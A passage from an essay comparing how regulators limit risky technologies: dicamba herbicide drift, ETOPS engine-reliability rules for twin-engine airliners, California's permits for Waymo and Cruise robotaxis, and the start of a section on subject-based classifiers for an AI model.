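| 2019 | Three fewer hours of spraying a day; last spraying 45 days after planting soybeans or 60 days after planting cotton | about 3,300 | — |
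| 2021 | Compulsory additive to reduce evaporation; 240-foot buffer downwind; last spraying on 30 June for soybeans or 30 July for cotton | 3,461 | about 1.1 million |

From the start, the label also banned spraying during temperature inversions, when warm air traps cooler air near the ground and dicamba vapour stays concentrated.

Complaints to state agriculture departments, a separate series, fell from 2,708 in 2017 to about 1,400 in 2018. Most of the drop was in Arkansas and Minnesota, which had imposed stricter rules of their own. In the other seven of the eight largest soybean states, the total barely changed, from 1,037 to 1,035.

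The area planted with tolerant seed doubled over the same year, from 27 to 56 million acres, so complaints per acre fell. The new conditions may have helped, but the switch to tolerant seed also left fewer fields that dicamba could damage.

### The forecast for 2021

Before the 2021 season, the EPA estimated that a 30 June cut-off for soybeans could have prevented 55% of the incidents reported in earlier years. A 55% reduction would have left about 1,500 of the 3,300 incidents in 2019. The agency also said it was 90% confident that the new conditions would keep dicamba from leaving the field.

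Tindall and colleagues reported 3,461 incidents in 29 states, more than twice the forecast, and injury across a 160,000-acre wildlife refuge in Arkansas. EPA acknowledged "little change in number, severity, or geographic extent". Some incidents may have been counted twice, and farmers planted 13% more soybeans in 2021 than in 2019, but neither is likely to explain so large a gap. The following year, the agency's draft risk assessment found no evidence that the 2020 measures had reduced incidents, according to DTN's *Nearly 3,500 Dicamba Reports* (2022).

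The true number of incidents in 2021 was probably far higher than the number reported. The EPA had compared its own records for 2018 with a Department of Agriculture survey of soybean growers and found about 25 incidents in the survey for each one reported to the EPA. At that rate, the 2021 reports would represent about 86,500 incidents. Nobody had repeated the survey, but Tindall and colleagues expected similar under-reporting.

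In a survey of nearly 300 Midwestern growers of fruit, vegetables and other specialty crops, only 6% reported herbicide damage every time they found it. About half worried about bad relations with neighbours, and 40% saw no benefit in reporting. Others feared losing an insurance payment or their organic certification.

Because so few victims report damage, the counts are a poor guide to trends. If the share of incidents reported fell from 4% to 3%, the number of reports would drop by a quarter with no change in the damage.

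### Forty-seven lawful hours

Weed scientists at Purdue University calculated that a farmer in their part of Indiana could have legally sprayed dicamba for 47 hours in June 2018, with only two days offering enough legal time for an eight-hour working day. The next label allowed spraying for three fewer hours a day. A farmer whose field was surrounded by vulnerable crops might have no legal hours, because the label required some wind but banned spraying when it blew towards those crops.

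Each new condition could reduce drift if farmers followed it, but it also made the label harder to follow. Weeds keep growing while a farmer waits for the right weather. Yet in a survey of applicators by an Illinois trade association, about 66% said their operators had been able to follow the label effectively, and another 28% said they could most of the time. Such answers are hard to check because regulators depended largely on users' own records, as with the doctors' signatures for fast-acting fentanyl.

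Following the label did not reliably prevent damage either. South Dakota investigated 23 incidents in 2021 and found no violation in eight of them. The most common violations in the other 15 were poor records and missing training, which do not themselves move the chemical off the field. Wind-speed limits and buffers work mainly against droplets. They do much less about vapour that rises two days later, after the weather has changed, and officials in many states blamed evaporation for most of the damage. The EPA could not determine how many incidents came from lawful spraying and how many from misuse.

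Some farmers also sprayed dicamba illegally. Monsanto began selling its dicamba-tolerant soybeans in 2016, before the EPA had approved any dicamba product for use over them, and some farmers used older, more volatile versions. Survey data suggest that this may still have happened on about 5% of tolerant soybean acreage in 2020. The EPA cited this misuse as a reason to approve the newer products, since farmers with a legal option might be less likely to misuse the old ones.

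### Neighbours who paid for the damage

The EPA valued an acre of soybeans at $410 a year, an acre of tomatoes at $5,900 and an acre of peaches at $7,300. A farmer protecting soybeans could therefore put a much more valuable crop at risk, and had little financial reason to consider that loss.

Making the farmer pay would have required finding out whose spraying caused the damage. Dicamba makes leaves curl into recognisable cups, but the cupping doesn't show which field the dicamba came from. In some South Dakota cases the nearest known spraying was one to two miles away, and Arkansas reported distances of up to 20 miles. Farmers also legally spray older dicamba products on maize, under fewer restrictions. Some officials suggested adding a chemical tracer to the newer products, but a tracer might not evaporate along with the dicamba.

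Even when investigators found a violation, the penalty was small. Investigate Midwest's *An explosion of pesticide complaints led to reforms in Illinois* (2025) examined nearly 780 complaints made in Illinois between 2022 and 2025, covering all pesticides, not just dicamba. Only 85 led to fines, totaling $52,750, or about $68 per complaint. A Kentucky grain grower told the EPA that some violators thought it "cheaper to pay the fine than lose yield by not spraying".

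Neighbours could protect themselves by buying dicamba-tolerant seed. Seed companies told the EPA that customers were doing this because they couldn't afford to have their soybeans damaged again. By 2020 about two-thirds of US soybean acreage was planted with tolerant seed, but farmers sprayed only about half of that with the approved products. Some of the rest was probably planted for protection, although farmers may also have chosen the seed for its yield.

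Monsanto, and Bayer after buying it in 2018, thus stood to gain seed sales from the damage their herbicide caused. Monsanto also investigated hundreds of complaints itself and concluded that evaporation of its product had caused "few if any" of them. It blamed older herbicides used on nearby maize but couldn't explain why complaints had soared only after the new products arrived. People with vineyards, vegetable gardens or old oaks had no tolerant variety to buy. In 2016 an argument over dicamba damage ended in the fatal shooting of an Arkansas farmer.

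### Simpler limits in some states

In 2018, Minnesota banned spraying after 20 June and on days above 85°F (29°C), and complaints fell from 250 to 29. Arkansas banned over-the-top spraying for almost the whole growing season, and complaints fell from 986 to 200. The remaining complaints suggest that some farmers ignored the ban. Illinois added no rules, and complaints rose from 245 to 330.

These comparisons favour a few simple limits over a long list of conditions. A farmer can plan around a cut-off date, and a neighbour who sees a sprayer in July knows that something is wrong. Later results were less clear. Illinois adopted similar limits in 2020 and its dicamba complaints fell from 723 to 145, but a court cancelled the federal approval that June, which may also have reduced spraying. Prairie Rivers Network, an environmental group, attributes some of the later decline in pesticide complaints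 to people giving up on the complaint system, because its own reports of tree damage kept rising, according to Investigate Midwest. Indiana had more than 130 incidents in 2021 despite a 20 June cut-off.

The EPA also made it harder for states to act. In 2020 it decided that states could no longer add restrictions through the quick procedure many had used. Illinois expected the alternative to take up to 120 days and two rounds of public comment.

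The agency later approved extra restrictions for several states, including Minnesota in March 2022. Complaints in Minnesota then fell from more than 400 to 14, apparently during that year's season, according to RFD-TV's *Dicamba complaints are down in Minnesota for several possible reasons*. The state's soybean growers' association thought a late spring might have contributed to the drop.

### What the courts held

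In June 2020 a federal appeals court struck down the approval that the EPA had renewed in 2018. Judge Fletcher, writing for the court, accepted that dicamba helped farmers control resistant weeds. But he held that the EPA had understated the damage and ignored evidence that even conscientious users found the label "difficult if not impossible to follow". The agency had also failed to consider the cost of pressuring farmers into buying dicamba-tolerant seed and the harm to relations in farming communities. So the EPA couldn't assume that a condition of use would deliver its full benefit without considering whether farmers could comply with it.

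The ruling came after farmers had bought that year's seed. The EPA let them use existing stocks of the herbicides until 31 July, as the Iowa State University Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Ninth Circuit Vacates EPA's Approval of Three Dicamba-Based Herbicides* explains. In October the agency approved the products again, this time for five years. Within a week, farmers' groups sued because they considered the new conditions too strict.

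The Arizona court cancelled that approval in February 2024 because the EPA hadn't given the public notice and a chance to comment. The court didn't decide whether the conditions were adequate, but it examined them when considering whether to leave the approval in force while the EPA corrected its mistake. It called the agency's reasoning "circular", because the EPA had assumed that the conditions would almost eliminate drift and so saw no need to estimate what drift would cost the neighbours. The court thought that hearing from those neighbours would probably change the decision. It also noted that farmers could switch to crops that tolerate another weedkiller, 2,4-D.

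### Approval for 2026 and 2027

The EPA proposed a new approval in August 2025 and took public comments. According to the National Agricultural Law Center, the proposal would have made three products available for at least fifteen years. On 6 February 2026 the agency approved them for only two growing seasons.

The EPA argued that farmers needed dicamba against resistant weeds. Bayer said growers valued the flexibility (AgTechNavigator, *Bayer readies Stryax herbicide launch, following EPA dicamba registration*, 2026), and the president of the American Soybean Association asked for "clear, workable rules" (Cotton Grower, *EPA Announces Reapproval of Dicamba Products*). The need is real, since Tindall and colleagues counted only three herbicides that still worked on the most resistant broadleaf weeds after the crop had come up. But dicamba is becoming less effective too. In tests in Tennessee,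 the labelled dose controlled only 40–60% of Palmer amaranth, a resistant weed.

EPA conceded that past use had caused environmental damage and called the new restrictions the strongest in its history. They halve the maximum annual amount of dicamba and allow at most two over-the-top applications, according to CropWatch's *EPA Implements Strongest Historical Protections for Over-the-Top Dicamba Use on Soybean, Cotton* (2026). Kansas State University's *EPA Approves Dicamba Over-the-Top Applications Through 2027* reports that the label also requires certified and trained applicators, detailed records and measures against runoff. Chemical Processing's *EPA Restricts Herbicide Use for Cotton, Soybeans* (2026) also reports controls on evaporation and limits on spraying in hot weather.

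A cap on quantity has the advantage of not depending on the wind, but it may change little in practice because farmers had already been limited to two over-the-top applications since 2019. According to the sales figures in the EPA's 2021 review, enough dicamba was sold to treat about 61% of tolerant acreage once. Farmers were treating roughly half of the tolerant acreage, so the average treated field received little more than one application.

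The new label also drops the fixed cut-off dates, according to Field Advisor. Heat limits address evaporation more directly and let farmers spray on a cool day in July. But Tindall and colleagues had warned that a temperature limit might be harder to enforce than a date, would be less predictable for farmers, and could miss hot weather in the days after spraying. Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Minnesota and South Dakota added their own rules, similar to those they had before 2024.

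In April, the University of Illinois warned growers of tomatoes, grapes, peppers and potatoes that the risk of dicamba drift had returned (Organic Grower, *Dicamba is back*, 2026). In July, during the first season under the new label, *A potent weedkiller can drift for miles, killing crops and trees* (Bauer, 2026) reported that the rules might not stop the damage.

The EPA plans to review damage reports and environmental data after the 2027 season and could withdraw the approval if the protections aren't working, according to RFD-TV's *EPA Greenlights Over-the-Top Dicamba Use Through 2027*. Complaints could fall because there was less damage or because neighbours had just stopped reporting it, so the EPA will need more than a count of them. Repeating the survey that found the 25-fold gap would show which had happened.

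## Twin-engine airliners: longer routes earned by engine reliability

The EPA repeatedly approved dicamba, expecting new conditions to prevent damage. US aviation regulators were more cautious with twin-engine airliners. They kept these aircraft close to airports until the engines had a record of reliability, then gradually let them fly farther away.

### From 60 minutes to 180

If one engine fails, a twin-engine airliner can fly on the other, but it has to land before that one fails too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore required every point on a twin-engine airliner's route to be within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at the aircraft's speed on one engine in still air. Aircraft with three or four engines were exempt. The FAA could grant exceptions, and the first, in 1977, allowed flights in the Caribbean up to 75 minutes from an airport.

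In June 1985, after airlines asked to fly twin-engine aircraft between the United States and Europe, the FAA set out how they could get permission to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport. It raised the maximum to 180 minutes at the end of 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific, but only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight. These permissions are known as ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) turned the guidance into binding rules and allowed for permissions beyond 180 minutes.

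The manufacturer first needs approval for the combination of aircraft and engine, usually after the world fleet has accumulated 250,000 engine-hours. Each airline then needs its own permission, because poor maintenance can make a good engine unreliable. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline normally had to operate the combination for a year before it could fly routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, and then fly under that limit for another year before it could go up to 180 minutes.

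The main test of an engine is its in-flight shutdown rate, the number of times it stops in the air per 1,000 hours of running, averaged over the latest 12 months. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets the maximum at 0.05 for approval up to 120 minutes, 0.02 up to 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that. A manufacturer whose engine qualifies only for 120 minutes must list corrections that would lower its rate to 0.02.

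With the Boeing 777, the FAA began to accept extensive testing in place of a service record. To qualify this way under current rules, the manufacturer must fix relevant faults known from its earlier aircraft and fly diversions of the maximum length on one engine.

### The chance of losing both engines

On an eight-hour flight, the two engines run for a total of 16 hours. At 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, one of them will stop on about one flight in 6,250, close to the figure that Defense Daily gives. The aircraft then depends on the other engine until it lands. If the flight lasts *T* hours, the diversion takes *D* hours and each engine has a shutdown rate of *r* per hour, the chance of losing both is approximately:

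(2 × *T* × *r*) × (*D* × *r*) = 2*TDr*²

At the 180-minute standard, this is 2 × 8 × 3 × 0.00002², or about one in 52 million. The table applies the same formula to each step. For the step beyond 180 minutes, the example is 330 minutes, the limit for many Boeing 787s.

| Longest diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Flights that lose one engine | Flights that lose both |
|---|---|---|---|
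| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 3,125 | 1 in 52 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 114 million |

The permitted distance grows at each step while the calculated risk falls. The figures overstate the risk in one respect, because they are calculated as if the aircraft were always at its maximum distance from an airport.

The FAA used similar reasoning when it proposed binding rules in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003). Its risk index multiplies the route length by the average distance to an airport and by the square of the engine shutdown rate. A 5,500-mile route that averages 800 miles from an airport scores 1,760 at a shutdown rate of 0.02. If the rate were halved to 0.01, the average distance could be 3,200 miles with the same score.

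The FAA concluded that at a rate of 0.01 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the risk of both engines failing independently was too small to limit how far an aircraft could fly. Other equipment would set the limit, such as the cargo hold's fire suppression system, which works only for a certain time. European regulators preferred a sliding scale, from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for ten hours.

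### Keeping the failures independent

Squaring the shutdown rate is valid only if the failure of one engine doesn't make the other more likely to fail. If one in every 1,000 shutdowns had a cause that also stopped the second engine, the chance of losing both at the 330-minute standard would rise from one in 114 million to about one in 6 million. Halving the shutdown rate would then cut the risk by only about half, instead of three-quarters.

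A single cause can affect several engines on the same aircraft. The FAA describes an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that nearly lost all three engines because mechanics had installed the same type of part incorrectly on each. Volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747. Between 1982 and 2007, the FAA recorded ten cases in which maintenance errors caused more than one engine to fail.

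The FAA's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* bars airlines from doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit if a mistake could disable them. If the airline can't avoid this, a different technician must work on each engine, or a second qualified person must directly supervise the one doing both. Someone must then test the work on the ground. Airlines must also monitor oil consumption and signs of deterioration, so that each engine has enough margin for a long diversion on its own.

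### When an engine or airline misses its target

An airline must report every in-flight shutdown to the FAA within 96 hours, along with events such as an engine that can't deliver the desired thrust. It must investigate the cause and propose a correction that the FAA accepts. If its shutdown rate exceeds a set threshold, it must also review its whole operation and report the results within 30 days. The threshold is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for permissions up to 120 minutes, 0.03 for most permissions above 120 and up to 180 minutes, and 0.02 for longer ones.

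Manufacturers must track the engine's in-flight shutdown rate across the world fleet. For 120-minute approval, the target is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, tightening to 0.02 once all the airlines have made the required corrections, according to the rule as reproduced by ARSA (2024), a trade association for repair stations.

An airline doesn't automatically lose its permission when it exceeds a trigger, partly because small airlines can exceed one by bad luck. In an example from the FAA, an airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulates 730,000 engine-hours a year and could have seven shutdowns while staying below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. An airline with ten aircraft would reach 0.014 after a single shutdown, which would stay in its average for a year.

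If the engines' true shutdown rate were 0.01, the small airline would have at least one shutdown in about half of all years. Two in a year would exceed the trigger of 0.02, and chance alone would produce two or more in about one year in six. The FAA therefore promised not to revoke a permission solely because of a high rate. It can shorten the permitted diversion or revoke the permission if repeated shutdowns point to a common or systemic problem that the airline hasn't fixed. A single event can also justify action, even if the rate is below the limit.

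Airlines and manufacturers also argued over what counted as a shutdown, since a narrower definition would lower their shutdown rates without making any engine safer. The FAA decided to count every time a pilot cycles the engine's start control, even if the engine then runs normally for the rest of the flight. It excluded automatic restarts by the engine's control system.

### The Boeing 787 in 2018

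In early 2018, about a quarter of Boeing 787s used a version of the Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engine called Package C. According to the trade publication AIN (2018), Rolls-Royce counted 380 of these engines in service, and their compressor blades had been known since 2016 to wear prematurely. Several engines had failed over the previous year, and inspectors had found cracked blades in many others.

Rolls-Royce then discovered that at high thrust, and at certain temperatures and altitudes, the airflow made some of the blades vibrate at their natural frequency, which over time could crack a blade and stop the engine. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains why the defect was especially dangerous far from an airport. When one engine stops, the crew normally increases thrust on the other, possibly for the whole diversion. This would expose the second engine,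 whose blades might already be cracked, to the same damaging conditions.

The two failures were no longer independent, so the formula for the chance of losing both engines no longer held. In 2003, the FAA had listed this kind of cascade among the main threats to long flights. A low shutdown rate could not have ruled it out, because the rate mostly reflects normal flying, when neither engine has to run at high thrust for hours. A manufacturer's tests might also miss a defect that develops only after years of service. Engineers found this defect by investigating failed engines and cracked blades.

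On 17 April 2018 the FAA cut the limit for these aircraft from 330 to 140 minutes, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). Grounding them would have taken a quarter of the 787 fleet out of service because of a danger that was greatest on long diversions. If the second engine were equally likely to fail in each minute at high thrust, the new limit would reduce the risk on the longest diversion by 58%. The actual reduction was probably larger, because blade damage accumulates, which would make the later minutes the most dangerous. Even a 140-minute diversion carried some extra risk, so airlines also had to keep inspecting the blades.

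The restriction depended on the condition of the engines. Aircraft with new or refurbished blades in both engines could keep their full range for the first 300 flight cycles, according to FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2018). In January 2019 the FAA also limited 787-8s with Package B engines, although the vibration was less severe in those engines and no US airline was flying them, according to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2019).

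The FAA estimated that the 2018 order would cost $1,190 for the 14 affected aircraft registered in the United States, or $85 each for the hour needed to update the flight manual. This estimate left out the cost of flying longer routes. ch-aviation's *FAA further limits Trent 1000 ETOPS* says British Airways had to change some transatlantic routes, and AirlineRatings' *FAA moves on Rolls-Royce Trent engine troubles* says the limit also affected flights across the Pacific. Air & Cosmos International's *New blade certified for Rolls-Royce Trent 1000* says the engine's various problems grounded some aircraft. Inspections and engine removals probably caused much of that disruption, so the cost of the distance limit alone is hard to estimate.

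Rolls-Royce designed a new blade, which US and European regulators certified around the end of 2018, according to its *Trent 1000 new Package C blade certified*. The first engines fitted with it were back in service by March 2019. In October the company announced a higher Package C limit as a step towards restoring full range. *Trent 1000 Package C ETOPS improvement* explains that installing the new blades permitted 330-minute flights again and ended the repeated inspections. Airlines therefore regained full range as they refitted their engines, without waiting for the whole fleet to be finished.

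### The safety record

Twin-engine airliners made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Before the programme began, the FAA thought the industry could do no better than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. By 2007 the rate had fallen to 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits better designs and aggressive maintenance by manufacturers trying to stay within the ETOPS limits. Engines on larger aircraft improved too. The FAA attributes this partly to the same efforts, though general progress in engine design may also have contributed.

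The FAA discusses two twin-engine airliners that lost all power. An Air Canada 767 took on too little fuel in 1983, before ETOPS, and an Air Transat A330 had a fuel leak in 2001 that its crew didn't know about. Both landed safely. More reliable engines would not have prevented either emergency, so the 2007 rules required new designs to warn the crew of low fuel while they could still reach a diversion airport.

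If no airliner ever crashed because both engines failed independently, that would be weak evidence that the limits were right. With 1,000 eight-hour flights a day, a shutdown rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours and a three-hour diversion, such a double failure would happen about once in 570 years. The same flights would have about 58 single shutdowns a year, so regulators could see within months whether reliability was getting worse, before anyone was hurt. With natalizumab, researchers had to wait for patients to develop a brain infection before they could work out who was at risk.

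An engine shutdown is also harder to hide than most failures that drug and pesticide regulators try to count. The crew, the mechanics and often the manufacturer know about it, and an airline that ignores the cause puts its passengers and staff at risk. Dicamba users had less reason to report damage because it mostly fell on their neighbours.

Between 1985 and 1988, the FAA had no set target for engine shutdown rates and kept requiring corrections as new faults appeared. Some airlines objected to repeated changes to aircraft that the agency had already approved. The target rate introduced at the end of 1988 gave regulators a standard for judging the fleet. From 1990, the FAA stopped adding requirements unless an engine missed its target or another unsafe condition arose. Manufacturers also knew how reliable an engine had to be before airlines could fly it on longer routes, which gave them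 a commercial reason to fix faults.

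## Driverless cars: permission by road, area and weather

A driverless car's software may drive without a human only under stated conditions, called its operational design domain, much as a twin-engine airliner's permission depends on its distance from an airport. The domain typically lists the types of road, the area, the maximum speed and the weather. For example, a company might let its cars drive themselves on a city's streets at up to 45 mph, but not on freeways or in snow.

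### California's sequence of permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers for rides in them. A company applying to the DMV has to state its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which its cars are designed to drive, and it needs the DMV's approval again before it enlarges the area where they operate, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

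A company tests its cars first with a safety driver behind the wheel and then without one before applying to offer them to the public. The rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require 50,000 miles of testing in each phase. They also require a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe.

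The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study in which human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car would have an 82% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash, so a clean record over that distance could not show that it was safer than a human driver.

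Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has moved through these permit stages slowly. It got its permit to test without a driver in 2018 and could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco from August 2023. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and much more of northern and southern California that November. The commission took until August 2026 to approve passenger service in the last of these areas.

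San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The commission's staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that the commission had already decided against giving local governments a say.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, won permission for paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco on the same day as Waymo. Less than two months later, on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet.

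Cruise employees met regulators the next day but didn't tell them about the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, citing the danger to the public and the missing information. Cruise later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV could have restricted Cruise to fewer streets or lower speeds. But to choose those limits, it would have needed an honest account of how the cars failed, and Cruise held most of the evidence.

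### Waymo's year on the freeways

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of testing there. Its freeway service eventually covered the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Mistakes are harder to correct at higher speeds. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 65 mph needs almost seven times as much road to brake to a stop as one at 25 mph. Even so, the industry had long expected freeways to be easier than cities because they have no jaywalkers or left turns across traffic, according to a Verge article quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

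Construction zones caused most of the problems. The table draws on Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and on *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed freeway lanes or construction zones | Response |
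|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven in the Bay Area, between traffic cones | Waymo paused freeway rides, issued a recall and updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight | Waymo updated the software again |
| 9 November | Three | California closed its freeways to Waymo's driverless cars, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide |

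In the May incidents, the software either gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. One passenger described the car driving through cones and swerving around trucks, and wrote that he "felt utterly helpless" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

The June update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, rank them above other hazards and slow down if they might already be in one. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Freeway rides for passengers in the Bay Area did not resume until about the end of July.

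On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo updated its software that day to keep cars away from closed lanes, but on 9 November three more drove into lanes marked off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

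On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar it from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways. A DMV spokesman called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). He said the cars had repeatedly entered zones where construction workers were present, despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents. Like the neighbours of dicamba users, these workers bore a risk from something that mainly benefited other people. Waymo called the episodes largely isolated, but it also stopped freeway rides in its other states, where the order did not apply.

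The order did not affect Waymo's city service. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 18 November the company was still providing more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. The DMV's April rules explicitly allow the agency to restrict a company's location, speed, weather conditions or fleet size, so it can bar the cars from the roads or conditions where they are failing instead of suspending the whole permit, as it did Cruise's. Nobody seems to have measured how the ban affected passengers, who had to take slower routes or find another way to travel.

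### What the 82% figure measures

Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, gives the difference in injury crashes as 841. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

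Waymo's researchers have estimated the human crash rate from police crash reports and approximate figures for the miles people drive in the same areas. They adjust for injuries missing from police records and for the time robotaxis spend on busy streets, where crashes are more common. Both adjustments tend to raise the estimated human crash rate, so the size of Waymo's advantage depends partly on the accuracy of these adjustments.

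The independent study found a smaller but still large advantage over about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The two results may not count the same kinds of crash. Waymo also keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles come from versions that no longer drive passengers, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, pointed out to Sataua.

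The overall figure is a poor guide to safety on freeways because most of the miles were probably on city streets. Waymo's earlier published comparisons excluded freeways, and its passengers had been using them in California for only about eight months by the end of June, with a pause in between. Suppose 5% of the miles were on freeways, the cars were no safer there than human drivers, and human drivers had the same rate of injury crashes per mile on both kinds of road. Waymo could still report an 82% reduction overall if its cars had about 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the city.

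Crash rates also leave out the behaviour that worried the DMV. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November, so they would not raise its crash rate. But each incident put a car where people might have been working on foot, which made it an early warning, like the shutdown of one engine on an airliner.

The comparison supports leaving the city service open. By Waymo's figures, replacing its cars with human drivers would lead to about three more injury crashes per million miles. Even if the true benefit were half that, suspending the whole service because of failures on freeways could injure more people than it protected.

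### Remote assistance

Waymo's cars can request help from a remote worker when the software can't determine with confidence what to do. The worker views the car's camera feeds and answers a question, such as whether a street is closed, or suggests a route around an obstacle, but the software still does the driving. This is a form of human escalation. Reimer told Sataua that the service relies on "a lot of human components behind the scenes".

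A car must detect a problem before it can request help. In some of the May incidents, the car didn't recognise the construction zone, so nothing triggered a request. Waymo's response included more remote assistance for cars that had already entered a construction zone. That could help a car leave safely, but only after it has made the dangerous mistake of entering.

Speed also limits what a remote worker can do. California's new rules give companies 30 seconds to answer a call from police, firefighters or other emergency crews. A car travelling at 65 mph covers more than half a mile in that time. On a city street, a car that can't handle a situation can often stop and wait for an answer, although it may block traffic. But stopping in a freeway lane can cause a crash.

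Many cars may also need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to thousands of dead traffic lights. The software could treat these as four-way stops, but cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm. The requests piled up, and cars blocked streets while they waited. In an emergency, when delays matter most, a team large enough for an ordinary day can therefore be too small.

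The DMV's rules set licensing, permit and training standards for remote staff. There is little public evidence on how often these workers prevent or approve mistakes.

### Two recalls and the way back

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet. Waymo owns the cars, so it can carry out a software recall by updating them itself.

One recall concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from its view. Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November, before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

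The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no permanent fix at the end of November. As an interim remedy, Waymo was keeping its driverless cars off all freeways, though it was still testing on them with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo had used a similar stopgap in the spring, when it found that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. While it worked on the software, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). A company can narrow its cars' operational design domain quickly, long before it knows how to correct the fault.

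Knowing when to widen the domain again is harder. Waymo returned to freeways in the summer after installing new software, but its cars were entering closed lanes again by October. NHTSA is investigating a similar problem with school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations happened after the company said the update was in place.

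Before Waymo's cars return, the DMV now wants the company to show that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not announced a date, and its public statements contain no numerical target like the engine shutdown rates that airlines must meet.

Such a target would have to count closures, because a car can drive thousands of miles without meeting one. If the software wrongly entered one closure in every 1,000, it would have about a 90% chance of handling 100 in a row correctly, and still a 5% chance of handling 3,000. Waymo can gather this evidence on its test drives, where a specialist can take over before the car reaches the cones. However, a major software change could mean starting the count again.

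## Claude Fable 5: one model with some subjects closed

Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5 by subject, much as Waymo's self-driving cars are limited to certain roads and weather conditions. Anyone could use the model for contracts, spreadsheets or most programming, but questions about viruses or hacking usually went to a weaker model.

### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and at first went only to members of a programme for defending important software. When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5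 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

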